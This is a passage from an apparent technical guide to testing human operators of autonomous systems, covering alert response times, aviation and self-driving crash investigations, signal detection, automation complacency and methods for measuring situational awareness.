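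| Alert | Time left at the alert | Alert to first input (s) | First input to first command (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | Up to about 70 s | 6.5–8.5 | 2.2–8.8 | 9.9–16.3 |
| Corrective alert | 25–75 s | 9.6–20.7 | 6.3–9.9 | 18.3–27.0 |
| Warning alert | Under 25 s | 3.8–4.8 | 4.2–6.1 | 7.7–10.4 |

Pilots responded most slowly to the corrective alert, but they used the time well, obtaining clearance from air traffic control before 65% of those manoeuvres, compared with 34% under the single alert.

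With the single alert, pilots responded on average well within the time available, but Fern classed 79% of the losses of separation that were the pilot's responsibility as slow responses (the text of the paper gives 75%). The alert did not show how urgent the situation was. When it appeared with 15 seconds or less remaining, pilots still waited for clearance 47% of the time. In the later simulation, they did so 20% of the time, and slow responses accounted for 13% of the losses. The displays also differed, so the new warning may not explain all of the improvement.

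A third simulation showed that a quicker response does not always change the outcome. Some intruders suddenly accelerated towards the pilot's aircraft, leaving at most about ten seconds to respond. Pilots responded in 7.0 seconds with a warning alert and 11.6 without one, but the two groups together failed to stay well clear in 99% of these encounters. The group with the alert kept more distance, 0.65 nautical miles against 0.50. When pilots had the full 55 seconds, they never lost separation. Fern cautions that pilots probably responded faster than they would in real operations, because they had no busy radio channel or secondary tasks.

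### From measured times to a standard

Fern wrote the paper for a committee of RTCA, which develops US aviation equipment standards, while the committee was deciding whether to require the warning alert. The committee's work led to RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2017), an edition that is no longer active. Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, described the forthcoming standard as including both the corrective and warning alerts. They also reported that NASA had used its response times to recommend a display that suggests a range of safe manoeuvres.

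Researchers also used the measurements to check whether the standard was safe enough. Flight tests might cover about a hundred encounters, while a computer can simulate millions, but the simulation needs a model of the pilot. Guendel and colleagues built one from three experiments with groups of 26, 27 and 50 pilots. Their model draws the timing, direction and size of each manoeuvre at random from distributions fitted to what pilots did. For the wait for air traffic control in their first experiment, they used a distribution of delays averaging 11 seconds, fitted to NASA's data. Random draws matter because a model that always responded after the average delay would never produce the slow responses that cause many of the losses.

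The results of such a simulation depend on how accurately the model represents a pilot. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, found that with some pilot-model settings, the simulated aircraft in some encounters swung back and forth and could not pass each other. They advise analysts to test a wide range of assumptions about the pilot. Simulator measurements also need checking, and NASA (2020) set up a flight test partly to do this, using pilots who did not know what encounters to expect.

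### Assumed times and the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers sometimes assume a response time instead of measuring one. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, gives pilots a specific instruction, and its designers assume pilots will follow it within five seconds. Guendel and colleagues cite earlier research in which real responses varied more widely.

Assumptions of this kind played a part in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS soon after take-off, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing followed federal guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise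 an unwanted movement and take "immediate action" against it. The assumptions it lists include no figure in seconds.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers produced the nose-down movement directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that caused it on the real flights. That fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, so the simulator pilots faced a simpler problem than the crews did. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses.

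The accidents also show how much a test's result depends on which response the tester times. A log that stopped at the pilots' first correction would have recorded a success on both flights. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain began to counter the first nose-down movement about three seconds after it ended. But the software was designed to push again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting, so the lasting remedy was to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew did this only after a second push, and the flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the final dive. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, although not fully at the end, and the NTSB reports no use of the cut-off switches.

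The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the Federal Aviation Administration develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A team timing how the search aircraft's operator responds to a failed sensor should therefore make the sensor fail, let all the resulting alerts appear, and keep timing until the operator has dealt with the problem.

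### Speed, accuracy and what timing misses

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. An operator who approved every diversion on sight would have excellent margins, but she would waste fuel by sending the aircraft to debris such as plastic drums. The ten trials above could not reveal this, because approval was correct in all of them. A fair test also needs trials with floating debris, where she should reject the diversion.

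Suppose operators take 8 seconds to judge an image on one display and are right 80% of the time, while on another they take 12 seconds and are right 95% of the time. The slower display is clearly better if operators have 20 seconds to decide, but if they have only 10, most of their correct answers on it would come too late. Testers can combine speed and accuracy by counting the trials in which the operator made the right choice in time. They also need to give everyone the same instructions, since telling operators to hurry or to be certain can change both speed and accuracy, even on the same display.

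The trade-off between speed and accuracy is harder to find in existing data. In Fern's comparison, pilots responded faster to urgent alerts, apparently without making more ineffective manoeuvres, although some now turned back towards their course too early. Ineffective manoeuvres rose from 21% to 57% of the pilots' losses, but total losses fell. If each display had about the same number of encounters, ineffective manoeuvres caused a loss in roughly 2% of encounters in both simulations, while losses from slow responses fell from about 7% to under 1%. Within a single test, slow answers may even be less accurate than fast ones, because difficult images take longer and cause more mistakes.

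The Department of Defense lists response time and accuracy among the useful measures of a human-machine team, but warns that they may not be sufficient. It also lists how well the team fulfils the commander's intent or the operator's instructions. It wants testers to account for stress, workload and fatigue, which can make the same operator slower on a different day.

Suppose the search operator sees a survivor in the image but rejects the diversion because she has just heard on the radio that a patrol boat is 200 metres away. She sends the aircraft on to an empty sector. The log would record a slow response and a wrong answer, although she made the best decision for the search.

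## Observe: did the operator receive and notice the information?

In trial 10 of the search-aircraft example, the operator never opened the alert, and the log did not record why. A lost survivor looks the same in the results whether the software failed to detect him, the alert reached the screen too late or in an unusable form, or the operator overlooked it. Testers therefore count sensing, display and noticing failures separately.

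Suppose a team runs 100 trials with one floating dummy in each:

| Step | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects the dummy | 80 | 100 dummies | 80% |
| Usable alert reaches the screen in time | 76 | 80 detections | 95% |
| Operator notices the alert | 57 | 76 usable alerts | 75% |

The operator and aircraft together find 57 dummies. If the operator noticed every alert, the total would rise to 76. Finding the other 24 would require better sensing or a better display.

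Testers need different evidence for each rate. To measure sensing, they place targets at known positions and vary the conditions. The Department of Defense's list of things to test includes sensor noise, calibration, sensitivity to the environment and the system's ability to monitor its own sensors. With self-monitoring, the operator wouldn't have to guess whether the lens has fogged. To measure the display, testers compare the screen recording with the software's log. The department lists display checks under orient, but they are included here because an operator can't observe information that the screen doesn't show.

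Noticing is harder to measure, because testers need a response that the operator could give only if she had taken the information in. Railways have long had drivers press pedals or buttons at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) notes that drivers can learn to do this automatically, even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation have declined. A click on "acknowledge" is similarly weak evidence that an operator has noticed something. Testers learn more by asking the search operator where in the image the shape is, although the question may make her more attentive than she would be on a real search.

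The operator may also spot a swimmer in the live video after the software has missed him. Testers should record these cases separately, because counting them as software detections would overstate the software's performance.

### Judging information against the task

An alert can arrive promptly and still be too poor to act on. Testers check six qualities of the information:

- **Accuracy:** does the marked position match the dummy's real position?
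- **Stated uncertainty:** when the software reports 80% confidence, is it right about 80% of the time?
- **Relevance:** does the alert concern something the operator has to deal with?
- **Completeness:** does she have everything the decision requires, including the fuel state?
- **Timeliness:** how old is the image when it appears?
- **Clarity:** can she read the screen correctly in the glare on a ship's bridge?

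None of these has a pass mark that suits every task. A position accurate to 50 metres is good enough to send the aircraft for a closer look, but not to drop a life raft beside a swimmer. A five-second-old image still shows roughly where a drifting person is, but a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second will have moved 300 metres since it was taken. The accuracy of a confidence score also depends on conditions. If the software is right 95% of the time in calm water and 65% in rough water, a score of 80% may be correct on average but misleading on any particular day.

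Improving one of these qualities can also make another worse. An alert that includes the wind, current, fuel and radar picture is more complete but harder to read, and a second pass over the target gives a more accurate image but delays it. The Department of Defense wants testers to evaluate whether the sensors are necessary or sufficient for the decisions the mission requires. Testers can evaluate the information on the screen in the same way, by removing or degrading one item at a time and checking whether operators' choices get worse.

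### Hits, misses and false alarms

Testers also need the debris trials here to catch an operator who reports a swimmer in every image. Signal detection theory uses both kinds of trial to measure how well a person separates signals from noise and how readily they report a signal. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) treat the theory as a fundamental framework for modelling human perception, which they equate with the observe stage.

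Each trial has one of four outcomes. If a swimmer is present, the operator scores a hit by reporting him and a miss by not doing so. If there is only debris, a report is a false alarm and no report is a correct rejection. Suppose three operators each look at 100 images with a swimmer and 100 with only debris:

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
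|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| C | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 20% becomes −0.84, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. For operator A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling swimmers from debris, and a negative c means they lean towards reporting a swimmer.

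Operator B finds more swimmers than A because B says "swimmer" more often, but B's sensitivity is no better. Operator C is better at telling swimmers from plastic drums. A clearer display or more training might bring A up to C's level, while telling A to report anything doubtful would only make A say "swimmer" more often, as B does. That might still be the right instruction, since missing a survivor is usually worse than wasting fuel on a drum.

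A test with equal numbers of swimmers and debris overstates how reliable an operator's reports would be in a real search, where swimmers are rarer. If only one image in 100 contained a swimmer and operator A kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 4% of A's reports would be correct. The rates would probably change as well. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* describes the vigilance decrement, a well-documented decline in people's ability to detect signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

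 The 2026 paper notes a similar pattern among people who monitor reliable machines: they check less as failures become rarer.

Realistic tests with rare signals produce little data. If an operator faces three signals in an hour, one miss lowers the hit rate by 33 percentage points, and a perfect score makes d′ impossible to calculate without a correction. The usual formula also assumes that signals and noise produce bell curves of equal width. On a continuous watch, testers must decide how to divide the time into trials before they can count correct rejections.

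### What eye tracking can show

An eye tracker records when the operator first looked at an alert, where else she looked, and for how long. These records are better evidence that she didn't read something than that she noticed it. If she never looked at a small, silent alert, she almost certainly didn't read it. If she did look, she may have been thinking about a radio call instead. She may also have noticed a flashing alert from the corner of her eye, or heard its alarm, without looking straight at it.

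The difference between looking at information and noticing it matters more when a system acts on eye data. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of using gaze to estimate whether an operator had already anticipated an alarm. If the estimate was that they had, the system made the alarm quieter and less conspicuous. The 24 participants, all engineering students, predicted alarms while controlling a simulated process. If a system like this treats a passing glance as anticipation, it will weaken the alarm for someone who still needs it.

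### Watching automation that rarely fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that monitoring automation can make people worse at detecting its failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

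After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation had changing reliability. The main comparison was of constant with changing reliability, rather than high with low, although the result is often taken to mean that better automation makes people less watchful. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. This suggests that a test in which the operator only monitors will overestimate how much she notices in actual use.

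*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a more recent study, tested what happens after people get used to a system. Drivers made repeated trips with a system that worked reliably until the end of the final drive, when it failed with an obstacle ahead. Based on the reported percentages, 19 of 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign and exceeding the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the obstacle. These figures don't show whether the late drivers failed to notice the obstacle or saw it and expected the car to brake. By themselves, they also don't show that the earlier drives made people slower to intervene.

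*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem with AI agents that write software. Each of the 36 participants supervised a coding agent on several Python tasks. The agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the automatic checks, or defective code that failed them. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, physiological signals and screen activity, and asked them how confident they were.

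Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never ran anything that could have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. Activity on the screen was therefore a poor sign of effective checking. After a failed check, people know something is wrong and only have to find out what, but they have to suspect a silent defect before they look for it. A test of whether operators catch unannounced failures therefore has to include such failures.

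### What the Tempe crash data show

In March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's sensor data with video of the operator, which makes it possible to line up what each of them was observing:

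| Seconds before impact | Car's automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, predicted to stay still | Looking down |
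| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Begins to steer |

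The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not alert the operator to the hazard until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and the system gave no alert when the delay began. A simulation by Volvo found that the car's original collision-warning system, which was switched off during automated driving, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

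Even without an alert, the operator could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, although the dashboard video shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so the test shows what was visible rather than what an ordinary driver would have noticed.

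The NTSB made a more cautious estimate. Because drivers on a curve tend not to scan outside their lane, it started from the point where the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. At the braking rate it used, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which would give the driver closer to 2.7 seconds before needing to brake. Either way, looking up one second before impact was too late.

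The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The video did not show the phone, so investigators needed the phone and tablet records to establish what she was doing.

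The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little attention to a system that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, which fits that explanation. But the television programme was already streaming before the car reached a public road that evening, so any complacency must have developed on earlier trips. We also cannot tell from one crash whether she would have watched television in a less reliable car.

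Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem sooner, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the operator's. After the crash, the company installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. These cameras can detect an operator watching a phone but may miss one who is facing the road while thinking about something else.

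## Orient: how is the operator's situational awareness measured?

Situational awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Testers measure it by asking the operator questions and comparing her answers with the truth. They ask because an operator can look at a display and still misjudge the situation. The search operator, for example, may read the fuel gauge correctly without realising that a headwind will slow the aircraft on its way back.

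### The three levels, and what autonomy adds

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, published the standard model of situational awareness in 1995. It has three levels, shown here for the search operator:

- **Perception:** she sees that the aircraft has 40% of its fuel left and that the wind is blowing from the direction of the ship.
- **Comprehension:** she realises that the aircraft will fly home against the wind, so it can't finish searching its sector.
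- **Projection:** she works out that it must turn back in six minutes.

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends this model to military testers partly because it fits easily with the OODA loop. Perception overlaps with observing, comprehension is the core of orienting, and projection gives the operator something to decide about. A test of orienting usually covers all three levels, because an operator who misreads the fuel gauge will also misjudge when to turn back.

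The operator of an autonomous system has to keep track of what the machine is doing now, what it will do next and the conditions in which it fails, as well as what is happening at sea. The remote pilot of the XQ-58A lacked direct information about what the aircraft was doing.

Autonomy can also make people less aware of the situation itself. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which an operator understood the situation less under full automation than under partial automation or none. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study in which people scored about half as high on awareness when they only monitored the automation as when they performed the tasks themselves.

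### SAGAT: freezing the task

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in 1988. It works as follows:

1. Testers interview experts to list the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires. This is a goal-directed task analysis, and the questions come from it.
2. During a simulated mission, at a moment the operator can't predict, testers freeze the simulation and blank the screens.
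3. The operator answers questions about the situation from memory.
4. The simulation resumes, and testers later compare the answers with the simulator's record or with the answers of experts who had full information.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking about 10 to 15 questions per freeze, keeping each freeze to two minutes or less, and giving operators three to five practice trials first. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good question concerns something the operator needs to know, has a clear meaning, and has an answer that is plainly right or wrong. "Is the search going well?" is a poor question because its meaning is unclear and its answer is not plainly right or wrong.

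Here is an invented set of questions and answers from one freeze in a simulated search. The aircraft has left its search pattern to look at a shape in the water.

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many alerts are open? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Perception | Which sector is the aircraft in? | C4 | C4 | 1 |
| Perception | How much fuel is left, to the nearest 10%? | 40% | 40% | 1 |
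| Perception | Is the aircraft searching, diverting or returning? | Diverting | Diverting | 1 |
| Comprehension | Does it have enough fuel to finish this sector and get back? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Comprehension | Does the helicopter's route cross its descent path? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Has the patrol boat already covered part of this sector? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Comprehension | Why did the software's confidence in this shape fall? | Glare | Shape too small | 0 |
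| Projection | Which map square will the shape be in after ten minutes? | D4 | C4 | 0 |
| Projection | In how many minutes must the aircraft turn back? (±2) | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Projection | What will the aircraft do after this pass if you send no command? | Resume its pattern | Keep circling | 0 |
| Projection | Will the next sector take it into rougher water than it was tested in? | Yes | Yes | 1 |

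She scores 4 out of 4 for perception, 2 out of 4 for comprehension and 1 out of 4 for projection. Her total of 7 out of 12 would hide this pattern, which is one reason Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores across levels. She read the fuel gauge correctly but didn't work out what the figure meant, so a larger gauge would not help her, whereas a countdown to the turn-back time might.

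Four of the questions are about the machine (what it is doing, how confident it is, what it will do next and what its limits are), and she got two right. The mistake about its next action could be the most serious, because if she turns to the radio expecting the aircraft to keep circling, it will fly away from a possible survivor.

Twelve answers from one freeze are far too few to rate an operator or a display. Testers need several freezes and several operators, and they learn most by comparing two designs question by question.

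The method is expensive because it needs a simulation that testers can stop and questions written for the particular job. Questions written for search aircraft operators would be little use for testing someone who supervises trucks. Although the marking is objective, the score also depends on the experts' judgement of what the operator ought to know.

### SPAM: asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the task running and the screens visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when she has time. The tester then asks it and times her answer. The idea is that an operator with good awareness already knows the answer or knows exactly where to look, so she replies quickly.

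Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried this with 12 air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. The instructors answered questions by telephone, some about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and some about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. They took almost ten seconds to pick up the phone and about four more to answer the question.

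Testers should record the delay before the operator accepts a question separately from the time taken to answer it, because the delay mostly reflects how busy the operator is, while the answering time measures awareness. They also need to record accuracy, because a fast wrong answer indicates poor awareness.

### SART: asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is a short questionnaire that operators usually fill in after the mission. In its simplest form they rate three things, often from 1 to 7: the demands on their attention, the attention they had available (supply), and how well they understood the situation. The usual formula is:

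SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose the search operator rates her understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 5. Her SART score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. On a quieter day, only her demand rating changes, to 2, and her score doubles to 5 − (2 − 5) = 8, even though she reports understanding the situation no better. Critics therefore object that SART largely measures workload.

Workload affects awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that when workload rose for people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, their awareness fell by about 20%. Researchers can only discover a relationship like this if they measure awareness and workload separately.

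A more basic difficulty is that operators can't report what they don't know they have missed. If the search operator wrongly believes the aircraft has 15 minutes before it must turn back, she will still rate her understanding highly. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART ratings and answers to factual questions, although some found a moderate one. Self-ratings were related to confidence and workload. The outcome of a mission could also bias them, since people who have just succeeded tend to think they understood what was going on.

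On a scale from 0 to 51, Durso's controllers rated their understanding at 44 and their awareness at 45 on average. The two ratings were so closely related that the controllers seem to have treated them as the same question. Yet in earlier scenarios they had missed about half the errors the researchers planted, such as a pilot reading back an instruction incorrectly. The controllers may have been more alert in the scenarios where they rated themselves, but their ratings aren't evidence that they were.

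Self-ratings are still worth collecting as a measure of perceived awareness. They take a minute and cost almost nothing, and comparing them with answers to factual questions shows whether an operator knows how much she knows. An operator who scores 7 out of 12 on the factual questions may go back and check the display if she felt lost, but has no reason to if she feels certain.

### Testing what the operator knows about the machine

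Freeze questions measure what the operator knows at one moment. Testers also need to examine her mental model, her lasting picture of how the machine works, because she uses it to predict what the machine will do. Manual 5000.101 doesn't specify how to test these predictions.

One way is to play back recorded missions, stop them at chosen points and ask the operator what the aircraft will do next. Testers check each answer against the recording. Suppose the aircraft carries on searching at 16 of 20 stops and changes its behaviour at the other four. An operator who is right at all 16 but at only one of the four scores 85%, even though she can barely predict the events that matter. Someone who always answered "carries on" would score 80%. Testers should include plenty of changes and score them separately.

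A boundary test examines whether she knows when the machine fails. Testers first ask her to name the conditions in which the software misses people, without showing her a list that might jog her memory. They then describe particular conditions and ask how many swimmers out of 100 it would detect. In this invented example, the measured rates come from earlier trials with floating dummies:

| Conditions | Measured detection rate | Her estimate | Difference (points) |
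|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sea, orange lifejacket | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Calm sea, dark clothing | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| Rough sea, orange lifejacket | 65% | 60% | −5 |
| Rough sea, dark clothing | 25% | 55% | +30 |

The operator understands the effect of waves but not of dark clothing. In a rough sea, she would greatly overestimate how strongly a lack of alerts suggests that nobody in dark clothes is in the water. Training could correct this, but a general warning that the software is sometimes wrong would not help her judge when to search the video herself.

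This test works only if somebody has measured the limits. If the developers have never tried the software on people in dark clothing, there is no correct figure to compare with her estimate. A software update can also change the limits and leave an experienced operator with an out-of-date mental model.

Knowing a limit in a classroom is different from noticing during a mission that the machine is approaching it. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested the second ability with a simulated aircraft. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) They taught participants that the autopilot would disengage if both of its flight computers failed in succession or if several other aircraft were nearby. During freezes, they asked about the autopilot at each level:

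- **Perception:** is the tracking task in manual mode?
- **Comprehension:** is the autopilot running on the secondary flight computer?
- **Projection:** do you expect the autopilot to fail within 15 seconds?

To answer the third question reliably, a participant had to combine the rule with the current state of the computers and the traffic. Smith and colleagues added these answers to others about fuel and radios, so the combined scores don't show how well people understood the autopilot. A test team that wants to measure this should report answers to the questions about the machine separately.

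### Do the questions test memory or disturb the operator?

Critics object that SAGAT tests memory because it hides the screens. An air traffic controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if she can find it at a glance, and Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at recalling information that is normally in front of them. Some researchers attribute awareness to the whole system of people, tools and displays, so they count a fuel figure on the screen as part of the team's awareness even if no one can recall it.

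Mica Endsley's reply relies on her 2021 meta-analysis, which, according to Moens and colleagues, found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. This counts against the idea that SAGAT merely rewards good memory, but it doesn't address the objection that operators may sensibly look up some facts on the screen instead of memorizing them. Testers can reduce that problem by asking what the fuel level means for the mission instead of the exact figure.

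The other common objection is that stopping the task changes what testers are trying to measure. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, argued that a question can act as a cue. After being asked about the helicopter, the search operator may watch it more closely for the rest of the trial. Endsley found 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT affected performance or workload, and none reported a harmful effect.

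That is reassuring, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that her method treated the lack of a significant effect as evidence of no effect. Small studies often miss real effects. An unchanged performance score also doesn't prove that the operator's attention was unchanged. Moens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether SAGAT alters awareness itself. A test team can check for itself by running some trials without freezes.

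SPAM avoids the memory problem because the screens stay on, but six of the 15 studies that used it in Endsley's analysis reported that it harmed performance or workload. Answering questions while flying gives the operator an extra task, whereas nothing can go wrong with the aircraft while the simulation is frozen. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, and operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when awareness is worst.

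### How closely awareness tracks performance

Endsley's meta-analysis found SAGAT much more sensitive than SPAM. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays or between novices and experts, 85.5% of the time. This rose to 94% in the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM detected expected differences 64% of the time. Moens and colleagues therefore call SAGAT the current gold standard, but note that all the evidence they present for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it.

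Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because Bakdash and colleagues report that a study could count as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Suppose a new display makes no difference, and a study tests ten independent questions at the usual 5% threshold. The chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chance alone can't explain 94%, but this rule favors methods that produce more results per study.

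The same problem affects the link between awareness and performance, which Bakdash and colleagues examined in detail. Endsley's paper, first published online in 2019, gave average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A correlation of 1 would mean that awareness and performance always rise together in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in performance that awareness accounts for, about 21% for SAGAT.

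However, Endsley had averaged only the results that were significant or nearly so. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be nearly significant on the test she used. Leaving out weaker correlations was bound to make the average high.

Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of her 46 papers and included all 241 correlations reported in usable form, more than half of which were not significant. The average correlation fell to 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance. Individual results varied so much that the plausible range ran from −0.19 to 0.66. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers left out 139 further results or mentioned them only as not significant.

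A later systematic review by some of the same researchers covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and found a similar average, 0.26. The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies and also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the association is, and the analyses that include non-significant results are more believable.

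Understanding may matter even when awareness scores correlate weakly with performance. An operator who understands that the aircraft must turn back may have no working radio link to command it, and one who misunderstands the situation may succeed by luck. Measurement error also weakens correlations. If an awareness score has a reliability of 0.5 and a performance score has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.44 will appear as 0.44 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or 0.26. These reliabilities are illustrative. Moens and colleagues found little good evidence on the reliability of SAGAT, and one study of nursing students gave values from 0.37 to 0.72.

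The choice of questions matters too. Durso and colleagues compared SAGAT, SPAM and SART on the same 12 controllers. To measure performance, an expert rated each controller's work and counted the control actions that remained when the scenario ended. Fewer remaining actions indicated more efficient control. The two performance measures were almost unrelated or even contradicted each other, depending on the scenario.

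Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left, but those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more left. The four who did well only on the present averaged 24 actions left, compared with eight for the two who did well only on the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may concentrate on the present at the expense of planning ahead. The study had 12 controllers and only three questions of each kind, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the two opposite effects would cancel out in a single total score, which is another reason to report the levels separately.

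None of the three methods predicted how many planted errors a controller would catch when working alone. Testers therefore can't infer from a high awareness score that an operator will notice a fault, or from a successful mission that she understood what was happening. If they want to know about both awareness and performance, they have to measure each separately.

### Predicting awareness from physiological signals

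Physiological sensors could in principle track awareness continuously without asking the operator any questions. Smith and colleagues tested this with 31 people, who each spent 24 minutes on simplified piloting tasks. They watched dials, took over steering when the autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and managed fuel tanks. Sensors recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

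The researchers stopped the simulation 12 times at irregular intervals. At each stop they asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn from a bank of 91. They trained statistical models to predict the scores from the signals and tested the models on held-back trials. The table gives Q², the share of variation in the held-back scores that the models predicted. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the models did no better than always guessing the average.

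| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model using all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

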